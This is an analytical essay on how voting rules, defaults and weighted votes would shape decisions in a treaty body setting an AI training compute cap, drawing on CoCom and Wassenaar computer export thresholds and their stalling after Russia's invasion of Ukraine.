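A simple majority can mean more than half of the members present and voting or more than half of all members, and the treaty has to specify which. Suppose three members of a seven-member council vote yes, two vote no and two abstain. The proposal passes if the rule is a majority of those present and voting, because abstentions normally don't count as votes. It fails if the rule is a majority of all members, which takes four votes. The book draft counts only those present and voting. The OPCW's council counts all its members on matters of substance, so abstaining there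 has the same effect as voting no.

A qualified majority of two thirds would take five of the seven votes.

Unanimity and consensus both give every member a veto. Unanimity requires every member to vote yes, but under consensus a government can let a proposal through without endorsing it, as Russia did in the OPCW's council in January 2019.

A treaty can also give vetoes to only some members. In the UN Security Council, a substantive decision needs nine of the 15 votes and no vote against from a permanent member. The five permanent members therefore need the support of at least four elected members. According to Forethought, powerful countries insisted on the veto, and small countries insisted on the high vote threshold.

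A crude way to compare these rules is to suppose that each of seven members is equally likely to vote yes or no. A proposal then passes half the time if it needs four votes, 23% of the time if it needs five, 6% if it needs six, and less than 1% if it needs all seven. In a council of 15, the chance of a unanimous yes is 1 in 32,768. But real governments do not vote at random, and the result depends a lot on their positions and on what happens if they adopt nothing.

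### Seven members and two defaults

Suppose seven members each have a preferred cap and always vote for whichever option is nearer to it on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, a cap double a member's preferred level is as bad for that member as a cap at half that level. Some exponents are fractional; for example, 10²⁴·³ FLOP is about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Member D, for example, prefers 10²⁴·³. A cap of 10²⁵ is 0.7 too high for D, so D would rather have any cap down to 0.7 below its preference, which is 10²³·⁶. The same arithmetic gives the ranges for the others:

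| Member | Preferred cap | Caps it prefers to 10²⁵ | Caps it prefers to 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10²³·⁵ | Between 10²² and 10²⁵ | Between 10²³ and 10²⁴ |
| B and C | 10²⁴ | Between 10²³ and 10²⁵ | None |
| D | 10²⁴·³ | Between 10²³·⁶ and 10²⁵ | Between 10²⁴ and 10²⁴·⁶ |
| E | 10²⁴·⁵ | Between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ | Between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ |
| F | 10²⁴·⁸ | Between 10²⁴·⁶ and 10²⁵ | Between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵·⁶ |
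| G | 10²⁵·² | Between 10²⁵ and 10²⁵·⁴ | Between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶·⁴ |

In this example, the cap in force is 10²⁵, and it stays unless the members adopt a new one. Under simple majority, A, B, C and D can pass any cap between 10²³·⁶ and 10²⁵. If members can keep proposing alternatives, they end at 10²⁴·³, because four members (A to D) prefer it to anything higher and four (D to G) prefer it to anything lower. The economist Duncan Black described this result, now known as the median voter theorem, in 1948.

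If a change needs five votes, E must also agree, so any cap between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ can pass. Much depends on who writes the proposal. If the council can only accept or reject a single text, A could pass a cap just above 10²⁴, while F would propose and pass 10²⁴·⁸, which is about six times higher. The book draft gives the Director-General the power to propose that text. If members could amend the proposal freely, they would end somewhere between 10²⁴ and 10²⁴·⁵, where no five of them agree on whether to raise or lower the cap.

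Unanimity can lower nothing. G already considers 10²⁵ too strict, so it rejects every reduction, including one as small as 1%.

Suppose the default is 10²⁴ instead, perhaps because the treaty says the cap returns to that level when members cannot agree. Four members want a higher cap, so a simple majority again ends at 10²⁴·³. A fifth vote for an increase would have to come from B or C, who are content with 10²⁴, or from A, who wants less. The cap therefore ends at 10²⁴ if the rule requires five votes or unanimity.

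| Votes needed | Result if the default is 10²⁵ | Result if the default is 10²⁴ | Existing caps that no vote can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 10²⁴·³ | 10²⁴·³ | 10²⁴·³ only |
| 5 of 7 | Between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ to 10²⁴·⁵ |
| 6 of 7 | Between 10²⁴·⁶ and 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ to 10²⁴·⁸ |
| 7 of 7 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁴ | 10²³·⁵ to 10²⁵·² |

The stricter the voting rule, the more the outcome depends on the default, which is what happens if members don't agree. Under simple majority, the default doesn't affect the final outcome. Under unanimity, it fully determines the outcome within a range whose top is 50 times its bottom. Negotiators who insist on consensus should therefore care more about the default than about almost any other clause.

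### A cap that loosens while members wait

Under consensus, any member can block a change to the current limit, as the United States and China can with their vetoes in Scher and colleagues' draft. This favoured stricter limits in the Wassenaar Arrangement, where members had to agree before raising outdated limits on computer exports. But if a cap needs repeated reductions, consensus would usually keep it looser, because any member could block each reduction.

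Suppose the cap is 10²⁴·³, training becomes ten times more efficient each year, and each of the seven members wants to hold capability at the level it preferred at the start. Each member's preferred cap then falls tenfold a year, and A, B, C and D can vote for a reduction almost at once. If the rule requires five votes, they must wait about ten weeks for E's preferred cap to fall below the one in force, and if it requires six, they must wait six months for F's.

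Under unanimity, the members must wait nearly eleven months for G to agree to a lower cap. By then D would want a cap of about 10²³·⁴, an eighth of the one in force. If efficiency only doubled each year, G would take three years to agree, but D's preferred cap would still be an eighth of the one in force. The size of that gap depends on how far G's preference is from D's, not on how fast efficiency improves.

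Unanimity would therefore delay reductions rather than prevent them, if G really wanted to hold capability constant. If G wanted its companies' models to keep improving, it might never agree to a reduction.

### Votes weighted by compute

Under weighted voting, a proposal passes if the members in favour hold at least a set quota of votes. *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (Mascareñas-Pazos, Lorenzo-Freire and Alonso-Meijide, 2025) gives an example of why votes and power differ. Three members have 4, 2 and 1 votes, and the quota is four. The largest member can pass any proposal alone, so the other two have no power even though they hold three of the seven votes.

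In the mathematics of voting, a member is a vetoer if no proposal can pass without its vote, and a dictator if it can also pass a proposal alone. A member whose vote never affects the result is a null player. If the quota in the example rises to five, the largest member becomes a vetoer but needs the vote of any one of the others to pass a proposal, so the member with two votes has no more power than the member with one.

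A power index measures this. To calculate the Banzhaf index, one of the best known, analysts list every combination of members that could pass a proposal and, in each one, mark every member whose departure would make the proposal fail. A member's index is its share of all the marks. With a quota of five, the largest member gets three marks and the others get one each, which gives 60%, 20% and 20%.

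To apply this to AI, one needs each country's share of compute. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports an estimate from October 2026, based on customs records, that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The estimate includes chips that China makes itself. It leaves 18% for everyone else, without a breakdown. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that by 2031 Europe will have about 5% of world compute and other countries apart from the United States and China about 11%. Dividing the 18% in the same proportion gives Europe 6% and the others 12%. If Europe and the others each voted as one bloc, the Banzhaf index would be:

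| Quota | United States (72%) | China (10%) | Europe (6%) | Others (12%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 75% | 70% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 85% | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 91% | 33% | 33% | 0% | 33% |
| 100% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

At a quota of 75%, for instance, the United States cannot win alone but can win with any one, any two or all three of the other blocs. That makes seven winning combinations, and the United States is essential to all of them. Each other bloc is essential only when it is the sole partner, so the United States gets seven of the ten marks and the others get one each.

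With these shares, the United States could pass a proposal alone at any quota up to 72% and block one alone at any quota above 28%, so every quota gives it at least one of these powers. China could block a proposal alone only if the quota was above 90%. Weighting votes by compute would therefore probably be unacceptable to China, the other government whose consent matters most.

China's share is about 18% if one counts chips instead of their performance, according to 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the same research. At a quota of 85%, China would therefore have a veto if the treaty counted chips but not if it counted computing power. Shares also change as countries acquire more compute, and 78% of the compute that countries acquired in the first half of 2026 went to the United States.

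Some chips are hard to count. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute. Epoch AI leaves them out of its figures on who owns compute. If a treaty gave votes for declared chips, China would have to admit having the smuggled chips to get votes for them.

A more basic objection to counting chips is that votes based on compute would grow whenever companies restrained by the cap bought more chips. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Basing votes on money paid into the organisation would be less awkward, but *The Global Democratic Deficit* (Druschke, 2026) finds that where contributions buy votes, large economies can steer an organisation's resources towards partners they prefer. In a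 compute body, the equivalent might be lenient treatment of an ally's exemptions.

### Limits on the largest member

Organisations with weighted voting have found ways to restrain their largest member. Intelsat, founded in 1964 to run a global satellite communications system, gave members votes in proportion to how much they used it. According to Forethought, the United States could have built such a system alone but wanted the diplomatic benefits of building it with others. Under the first rules, the United States always held more than half the votes, but important decisions needed its agreement plus another 12.5% of the votes, so at least some European members had to agree.

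For certain decisions, including the budget and satellite launches, the extra share fell to 8.5% after 60 days, so the Europeans could not block them indefinitely. A compute council could use a similar rule. A reduction might need five votes out of seven when the Director-General first proposed it and four a month later, which would give governments time to negotiate but make stalling less useful.

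From 1973 Intelsat limited the United States to 40% of the votes, however much it used the system. If a compute treaty did the same and divided the other 60% in proportion to compute, the United States could no longer pass anything alone. Under a simple majority it could not block anything alone, but it would still have half the voting power on the Banzhaf index, because it could form a majority with any one of the three other blocs. Under a two-thirds quota it would keep its veto, because the other blocs, with 60% between them, could not reach the quota without it.

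The index also rises if the other votes are split among several members. At ITER, the international fusion project, the EU has 45.6% of the votes and each of the six other members has 9.1%. If ITER decided everything by simple majority, the EU could win with only one partner, while the others could win without it only if all six agreed. The EU would then have 84% of the power on the Banzhaf index. ITER avoids much of this imbalance by requiring unanimity for many decisions.

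Vote shares are hard to change later. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in economic trouble, requires 85% of the vote to revise the quotas that its members' votes depend on. The United States, with about 16.5%, is the only member that can block a revision alone. Forethought considers China and Europe underrepresented and notes that the 85% requirement has blocked a correction. AI compute shifts between countries much faster than economic output does, so fixed vote shares in a treaty would go out of date sooner.

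### Two majorities at once

A double majority could require a majority of states and a majority of their compute. Such a rule is usually meant to settle the dispute between states that want equal votes and states that want votes in proportion to what they contribute. *Reconciling Power and Equality* (O'Neill and Peleg, 2000) describes a rule for such disputes as the natural analogue of a two-house parliament and traces it to a Jewish community in seventeenth-century Moravia.

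In the Council of the EU, a proposal from the European Commission needs the support of 55% of member states, representing 65% of the EU's population. The required share of states rises to 72% if the proposal comes from elsewhere. Blocking a proposal on population takes at least four states, so the three largest cannot do it alone. The Montreal Protocol instead requires majorities among both developing and developed countries when its parties vote to tighten limits.

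Suppose one of the seven members holds 72% of the compute, the default is 10²⁵, and a change needs a majority of both members and compute. The result depends on which member has the compute:

| Member with 72% of the compute | Result if only compute counts | Result under the double majority |
|---|---|---|
| D | 10²⁴·³ | 10²⁴·³ |
| F | 10²⁴·⁸ | Between 10²⁴·⁶ and 10²⁵ |
| G | 10²⁵·² | 10²⁵ |

If only compute counted, G could raise the cap above 10²⁵ by itself. A double majority would prevent this because no other member wants an increase, but the other six still could not lower the cap against G's wishes. The rule would therefore protect small states from a dominant power that wanted to loosen the cap, but would not help them tighten it. If several members owned large amounts of compute and none had more than half, a double majority would work much more like an ordinary majority.

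### Which rules governments choose

Posner, in *Voting rules in international organizations*, finds the variety of existing rules bewildering and says the EU's "defy any simple description". Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, offer the main theory of why the rules differ. They distinguish decision costs, the time and effort needed to get enough members to agree, from exploitation costs, the harm a member suffers when the others outvote it. Requiring more votes raises decision costs and lowers exploitation costs.

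Slow negotiations and lost votes would both do unusual harm under a compute cap. The cap loosens while members negotiate, and a government that loses a vote might have to stop its most valuable companies from training their next models.

The theory predicts that states with similar interests will accept a rule that requires fewer votes, because they have less to fear from each other. Patient states should accept one too, because they are more willing to lose today's vote if they expect to win later ones. Posner and Sykes expect rich states to be more patient, and therefore expect stricter rules in bodies that include both rich and poor states. A compute council would include both, along with two rivals, so its founders would probably favor a strict rule even though it would serve the cap badly.

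Posner and Sykes consider every existing voting system unsatisfactory, and attribute this more to an intellectual problem than to great powers. No common rule both allows efficient decisions and protects members' legitimate interests. They suggest quadratic voting, in which a member pays the square of the number of votes it buys, so one vote costs 1 unit and ten cost 100. Because each additional vote costs more than the last, members should buy votes roughly in proportion to how much they care about the outcome.

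In theory, quadratic voting would let a few states with a lot at stake defeat a majority that barely cared. For a compute cap, however, the richest governments could best afford votes, and a poor country that feared a catastrophe could not buy many. Posner and Sykes concede that the method may be too new to adopt soon.

Data on real organisations partly support the idea that governments guard their vetoes when they have much at stake. Forethought summarises work by Daniel Blake and Autumn Payton (2015), who recorded the original voting rules of 266 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1944 and 2005. About 45% began with majority voting, 35% with unanimity and 20% with weighted votes. In the study's statistical model, security organisations were 48 percentage points more likely than others to choose unanimity.

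Organisations with more founding members were less likely to start with unanimity. With other characteristics held constant, the chance was about even for an organisation with five founding members, about one in four with 15, and close to zero with more than 40. Weighted voting was most common in development banks and in organisations that regulated trade in a single commodity, where a few states' money or goods were essential. The presence of a great power raised the chance of weighted voting by about eight percentage points.

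A compute treaty would have all of these features, since it would concern security, need wide membership and depend on a few states with most of the chips, so the data do not point to a single rule. The data also describe each organisation's highest body, usually an assembly of all members, whereas a smaller council would probably set a cap. Governments sometimes let a council decide security matters by majority vote, as they do with the IAEA's Board of Governors. The rules that governments chose are also not necessarily the ones that worked best.

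Organisations that are allowed to vote often prefer to decide by consensus. Gould (2016) recorded the decision rules of 219 organisations and found an abrupt rise in the use of consensus. The voting rule still matters in such cases because governments know who would win a vote. A lone member that would be outvoted has little reason to object, but one with a legal veto can hold out for concessions.

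Technical bodies offer a somewhat encouraging precedent for majority voting. According to Forethought, the unions that governments set up in the nineteenth century to coordinate technical matters were early to replace unanimity with majority voting. Unanimity had proved impractical, the unions' powers were narrow, and the experts who often represented members accepted defeat more readily than diplomats did. A compute council would have the same practical need for majority voting, but its powers would be much broader.

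### Deals, threats and insincere votes

The seven-member example assumes that governments care only about the cap, but in practice they could trade. Lowering the cap from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴·³ moves A, B, C and D each 0.7 closer to what they want, and E 0.3 closer. It moves F 0.3 and G 0.7 further away. If the same distance were worth the same to everyone, the winners would gain 3.1 in total and the losers would lose 1.0. The winners could compensate F and G, for instance with money or access to permitted AI services, and still be better off. With such a deal, a reduction could pass even under unanimity.

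But G would then have a reason to exaggerate its objections. F might object too, even to a reduction it wanted, once it saw that objectors got paid. If the cap needed lowering several times a year, the members would have to negotiate new payments each time or agree in advance on a formula for them.

Threats to leave have the opposite effect, because they can turn a majority rule into something close to a veto. Suppose G would quit if the cap fell below a fifth of the level it preferred. The other members could still outvote G, but to keep it in the treaty they could go no lower than 10²⁴·⁵, which is 1.6 times the cap a simple majority would otherwise choose. The more chips G had, the more seriously the others would take the threat.

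Exit rights can also persuade weaker states to join. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans studied organisations founded between 1945 and 2014 and found that exit clauses were more common where members decided by majority or weighted voting than where they decided unanimously. They interpret the clauses as insurance against later changes that a state cannot block. The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* gives the example of the IMF's founding in 1944, when Western powers claimed more votes and weaker states worried about what those votes would allow. Exit clauses have a serious drawback for a compute cap, because a state that leaves may start training the models that the treaty forbids.

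A majority can also pressure a state that blocks it by leaving the treaty and forming a new one. When some members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade resisted new obligations in the 1990s, the major trading powers withdrew and joined the new World Trade Organization. The others had to accept the new obligations or lose the old agreement's benefits in trade with those powers. Supporters of a lower compute cap could do the same with a stricter treaty, but only if they controlled something the holdout needed, such as chips or the machines that make them.

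The example also takes the proposal as given, but its author may have adjusted it to keep a state from leaving. Malis, Rosendorff and Smith model an organisation whose secretariat adjusts its recommendations in this way to keep powerful states taking part. A Director-General who expected G to quit over a cap of 10²⁴·³ might propose 10²⁴·⁶ without saying why, and the vote would not show how much influence G had. The secretariat's duty to publish the cap that the evidence supports would at least make such an adjustment visible.

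Members may also vote against proposals they prefer to the default. Suppose the default is 10²⁵, five votes are needed, and E proposes its own favourite cap, 10²⁴·⁵. A prefers this to 10²⁵, but if it passes, no five members will agree to go lower. A could defeat the proposal by voting no, then propose 10²⁴·¹. E would still prefer that to 10²⁵ and might accept it. But E might refuse, hoping A would give in first, and the cap would stay at 10²⁵ while they waited.

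Insincere voting is a particular problem under unanimity, because a member with mild doubts about the evidence can't vote no without killing the proposal. *Get Rid of Unanimity* argues for majority rule with veto power instead. Members would vote yes or no based on the evidence, and could separately veto a proposal they found intolerable. Two doubtful members could then vote no without stopping a reduction that the other five supported. This would probably make the votes more informative, but G could still veto every reduction.

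## Consensus in practice: computer thresholds under CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement

Between 1991 and 2021, governments raised the speed above which a computer needed an export licence at least a dozen times. Every member of the group that kept the control list, first CoCom and later the Wassenaar Arrangement, had to agree to each change. The limits governed computer exports rather than the training of AI models, but they are the closest precedent for a compute cap in subject matter.

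### From CoCom to the Wassenaar Arrangement

The United States and its allies created the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) in 1949 to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc. It had no founding treaty and eventually had 17 members: Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. They met in Paris and had to agree unanimously on both the lists of controlled goods and individual sales of those goods, so one government could stop another's companies from selling a listed computer to Moscow.

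CoCom closed in March 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began in 1996 with 33 founding states, according to *General Debate Statement* by Molnár (2026), the head of its secretariat. It now has 42 members, including Russia, Ukraine, India and nearly all EU countries, but China has never joined. All members normally meet in a plenary once a year, usually in December, and decide by consensus, according to NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement*.

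Under the new arrangement, members gave up CoCom's veto over individual sales, and each government decides for itself whether to license an export. If it approves a sale of a sensitive item that another member has recently refused, it only has to notify the others. The agreed list has no legal force of its own and restricts companies only once governments have copied it into national law.

This discretion makes consensus easier to reach, because a government that accepts a threshold still decides how to apply it. A compute cap could not leave members the same freedom, because it would restrict very little if each government could license its own companies to exceed it.

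Members send proposed changes to the Experts Group, which works on them during the year and makes recommendations to the plenary. The group consists of officials who speak for their governments, not as independent experts. They know both the technology and what their governments will accept, so they can settle most numbers before the plenary meets. But nobody in the process has the job of reporting what the evidence supports when governments would prefer something else.

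Decisions then take time to become national law. The United States put the December 2021 decisions into effect 14 months later, through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023).

### Three measures of a computer's speed

In the 1980s CoCom limited computers by their processing data rate, roughly the number of bits of instructions and data a processor could handle per second. In June 1990 members lifted controls on computers rated at up to 275 million bits per second. The measure suited machines with one processor that carried out instructions in order, but it was a poor guide to machines with several processors working in parallel.

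The 1991 list replaced it with composite theoretical performance, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The formula adjusted each processor's peak rate for word length, the number of bits in each operation. A 64-bit operation counted in full and a 32-bit one as two thirds. The formula then added the adjusted rates, discounting most of them because linked processors lose some speed.

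By the early 2000s this measure made cheap computers look too powerful. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that ordinary chips had gained many short-word operations for sound and video. Counting these operations could double a machine's apparent capacity for scientific work. The old measure also arguably understated the performance of vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a long row of numbers at once and which American officials considered more important for national security.

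Officials considered simply counting processors, or adding memory speed and connection speed to the formula. They found that every alternative was hard to define or needed even more confidential data from manufacturers.

The measure that members adopted in December 2005, adjusted peak performance, counts only operations on numbers of at least 64 bits. Its unit is the weighted teraflop (WT), based on trillions of operations per second:

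APP = 0.9 × (speed of vector processors) + 0.3 × (speed of other processors)

The new limit was 0.75 WT. A cluster of 500 ordinary processors, each performing 5 billion operations per second, has a raw speed of 2.5 trillion operations per second. Multiplying the 2.5 by 0.3 gives 0.75 WT, exactly the limit. A vector machine would reach the limit at a third of that raw speed, about 0.83 trillion operations per second.

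It is harder to compare 0.75 WT with the previous limit of 190,000 MTOPS. For its lesser national thresholds, the bureau found a chip whose MTOPS matched the old number, calculated the chip's APP and rounded up. The Intel 386, a common processor of the late 1980s, matched a threshold of 6 MTOPS and came out at 0.00001 WT. At the same ratio, 190,000 MTOPS would be:

(190,000 / 6) × 0.00001 ≈ 0.32 WT

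By this rough conversion, the new limit was more than twice as high as the old one. The conversion ratio varies between machines, but other evidence also suggests that the limit was loosened considerably. Since 2002 the United States had licensed the export of 29 computers above the old limit, under extensive conditions, and 28 of them would need no licence under the new limit.

Whenever a compute review body changes its counting rules, its staff should publish the old cap in the new unit, so that members can vote separately on the counting method and the level of the cap.

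The 2005 measure is also outdated because it ignores operations on numbers shorter than 64 bits, while AI developers now train models mostly with operations on 16 bits or fewer. NVIDIA's B200 chip performs more than twice as many 16-bit operations per second as the older H100, but only about 40 trillion 64-bit operations per second, compared with the H100's 67 trillion. The B200 therefore ranks below the H100 under the Wassenaar measure, even though it is the better chip for AI.

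The United States wrote its own measure to restrict AI chips. The measure, set out in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800, more than three times the main threshold of 4,800.

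### The limit from 1991 to 2021

The table gives the level above which the multilateral list covered a computer. The MTOPS figures from 260 upwards come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2006 rule and its *High Performance Computer Update* (2003). Later increases appear in the American rules that implemented each plenary's decisions, including the Bureau's rules for 2009 and 2013 (the latter published in 2014) and the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2012) and *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016).

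| Date | Limit | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 12.5 MTOPS | – |
| By 1995 | 260 MTOPS | 21× |
| 1998 | 2,000 MTOPS | 7.7× |
| By 2002 | 28,000 MTOPS | 14× |
| December 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | 6.8× |
| December 2005 | 0.75 WT | New measure |
| December 2009 | 1.5 WT | 2× |
| December 2011 | 3 WT | 2× |
| December 2013 | 8 WT | 2.7× |
| December 2015 | 12.5 WT | 1.6× |
| December 2016 | 16 WT | 1.3× |
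| December 2017 | 29 WT | 1.8× |
| December 2021 | 70 WT | 2.4× |

Members thus reached agreement regularly, but they were cautious. From 2005 to 2021 the limit rose 93-fold, while the speed of the world's fastest supercomputer rose about 1,600-fold, so the limit fell much further behind.

### How well the increases were justified

From 1998, American law required the president to justify to Congress each increase in the US computer threshold for countries of concern, such as China and Russia. The president had to report whether other countries already sold such computers, every militarily significant use for them, and how those uses would affect national security. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, repeatedly found these justifications inadequate.

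The United States relied on a Stanford University study when it relaxed its computer export rules in 1996. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) found that the study lacked evidence for its conclusion that the computers had become uncontrollable, and that it had not assessed what countries of concern could do with them. The executive branch defended another increase in the threshold in July 1999 by calling computers "widely available" and "uncontrollable", but neither law nor regulation defined either term.

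GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) called the whole system of computer export controls ineffective. The controls applied to individual machines, so a buyer could link many slower computers, none of which needed a licence, into one that exceeded the limit. A compute cap is less vulnerable to this because it counts the total for a training run, however many chips share the work. But inspectors who monitored only large clusters could still miss a run spread over many small ones.

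In January 2002 the president raised the American threshold from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), the report justifying the change concentrated on how easily countries could buy such computers. GAO called for "more thorough analysis" in the subtitle of its review.

GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) is the most detailed review of the change to 0.75 WT. Auditors could not tell why officials had chosen that number over the others they considered, because the agencies had not documented the steps. Officials had relied partly on the Top500, a public list of the fastest supercomputers based on figures reported by the machines' owners or makers. They had also identified 15 computing platforms that would no longer need review, but left them out of the report to Congress.

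The Commerce Department replied that it had spent two years on a thorough review and had checked the list against military test data. It also cited support from Japan and other Wassenaar members, but that support was partly based on the same list. The Defense Department argued that the law's requirement was impractical because nobody could analyse every possible military use of computers while the technology changed so quickly.

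That defence is partly persuasive. The GAO was assessing the paperwork, and a poorly documented number can still be sensible. It was also reasonable to consider availability, because an American ban achieves little if a buyer can get the same machine elsewhere. But availability only shows which computers governments could still control, and the law also required an assessment of how dangerous they were.

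The order of events also weakened the review. The United States proposed 0.75 WT to the arrangement in April 2005, members agreed in December, and the president sent the justification to Congress the following February. By then, Congress could hardly have insisted on a different number without departing from what the US government had just negotiated.

A compute treaty should require the reasons for raising a cap to be given before the vote, with time for outside experts to challenge them. Waiting is more dangerous when the vote is to lower a cap, so the full reasons could follow a month later.

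### Why members kept agreeing

If a limit was not revised, it soon covered ordinary computers. The first MTOPS limit, 12.5, was only about twice the speed of an Intel 386. In 1999 Apple advertised the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer, by boasting that export rules treated it as a weapon. Such a limit was hard to defend because it required the same paperwork for an office computer as for a weapons laboratory's supercomputer.

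Governments knew before CoCom closed that fixed computer thresholds become outdated. In February 1994 the Bureau of Export Administration (1994) raised the American definition of a supercomputer from 195 to 1,500 MTOPS in one step. A few years earlier the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, had called fixed thresholds obsolete and proposed tying the limit to advances in computing, but members kept negotiating each number.

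Computer companies also wanted the increases. They complained that the restrictions only hurt American business, according to the Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*. A great deal of trade was at stake. GAO's *Computer Export Controls* reports that 4,092 high-performance computers were approved for export to sensitive countries between November 1997 and August 1999.

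No member had much reason to object to a higher limit. Russia was a member, but the United States required licences for computer sales to it, so a higher limit made it easier for Russia to buy them. China, the buyer that most worried American officials, was not a member and so could not block the list or bargain over it.

A government that didn't want to wait for consensus could also use its discretion over licences. The United States raised its threshold to 190,000 MTOPS in January 2002, and the Wassenaar Arrangement adopted the same number eleven months later. This discretion kept slow decisions from causing much friction. Under a compute cap, it would let a government raise the limit for its own companies first and seek the other members' agreement afterwards.

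These pressures would mostly work against lowering a cap. Faster hardware made a fixed export limit stricter each year, so exporters quickly noticed and complained. Better algorithms make a fixed compute cap looser, so companies would have no reason to object if members failed to act. They would lose no sales, and no ordinary computer would become illegal.

### What stalled after the invasion of Ukraine

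Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, two months after the last increase in the computer limit. Both countries are members of the arrangement, as are most of the governments that then imposed sanctions on Russia. The arrangement's founding document has no procedure for expelling a member, and Russia could block an attempt to add one.

Helder, in *EU Updates Dual-Use Export Control List*, writes that Russia has since vetoed additions to the list. The explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) more generally attributes the small number of changes in 2024, across the arrangement and similar groups, to difficulties in reaching agreement "as a result of the behaviour of Russia". The arrangement's deliberations are confidential, so outsiders cannot check who objected to each proposal or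 why.

The main additions that failed to reach consensus were controls on quantum computers, advanced chips, and chipmaking equipment. The EU later adopted some of the missing controls on its own. The University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* explains that the EU's new list covered risks on which the export-control groups could not agree unanimously.

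The plenaries still adopted some changes. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024), members added suborbital spacecraft and technology for producing certain metal powders used in 3D printing. They also clarified the entry on a material for making semiconductors. The *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists updates on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic materials. Members also removed some temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer mattered militarily.

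Neither statement mentions a change to the computer limit. The next plenary was due in Vienna in December 2026, but its results were not public by 5 December.

The arrangement has therefore slowed but not stopped. Russia did not veto everything, and members could still agree on corrections and a few new controls. But they could not agree on chip controls, the ones that matter most for AI. A compute body that also required consensus might keep updating its definitions and reporting forms while the cap stayed the same.

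### Matching controls without Russia

Like-minded governments responded by putting the same controls into their own laws, an approach commentators have called "Wassenaar minus one". Spain, Japan and the Netherlands acted in 2023, and France, Britain and the United States in 2024. The American rule of September 2024, which covered quantum computers and some chip-making equipment, also rewarded countries with equivalent controls by letting them receive many of the items without individual licences.

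National lists are quick to write but hard for companies to follow. A compilation of EU members' national controls by the Official Journal of the European Union (2026) runs to 60 pages and includes powers to require licences even for unlisted goods. In January 2024 the Commission had already called for uniform controls in all 27 EU countries.

EU law allows the Commission to update the common list only in line with commitments that member states have accepted in international groups or treaties. On 23 May 2025 the member states told the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The Commission treated these as a sufficient basis for an update, even though the arrangement had not adopted them.

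The Commission adopted the new list on 8 September 2025. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU then had two months to object, and the list took effect on 15 November. It added controls on quantum computers, chip-making equipment and some advanced chips. The process took just under six months from the members' notice. It relied on the agreement of all 27 EU members instead of all 42 Wassenaar members.

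The EU has since repeated the method. In September 2026 the Commission extended EU export controls to equipment for making and inspecting the masks used to print the most advanced chips, and to more computing chips, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). The update combined decisions that Wassenaar had taken in 2025 with commitments that only the EU members had accepted. It took effect on 20 November, AEB's *Check your material master* (2026) reports. In its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), the Commission also asks to keep its power to make these updates for another five years.

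Requiring consensus delayed these controls and made them less uniform, though it did not prevent them. The first American rule on advanced AI chips took effect in October 2022, about three years before the EU began to add such chips to its common list. The delay gave governments outside the group time to buy items they expected to lose access to from companies in countries that were slower to adopt controls.

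### Whether a lower cap could work without a rival

The Wassenaar workaround succeeds, as far as it does, because Russia doesn't have to comply with it. Russia's veto keeps the controls off the arrangement's list but doesn't stop other governments from restricting their own exporters. If enough of the world's suppliers take part, Russia cannot buy the goods legally.

A compute cap restricts what each country trains at home. If the United States and its allies adopted a lower cap after China had vetoed it, their own companies would have to stop the larger runs, while Chinese companies could continue up to the old cap. Few voters or companies in the United States and allied countries would tolerate that for long. Chinese companies would face the same problem if China adopted a lower cap alone.

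The allies could add export controls that block sales of chips or chip-making machines to any country that rejected the lower cap. That would be a serious threat to countries that depend on imports, such as the Gulf states, but a weaker one to China, which makes some of its own chips and already has enough for many training runs.

The method would be nearly useless if the United States were the holdout, because the other members would hold perhaps a quarter of the world's AI compute and the lower cap would not apply to the largest developers. The Dutch and Taiwanese governments could threaten to withhold machines or chips, but that would risk their relations with a country both rely on for defence.

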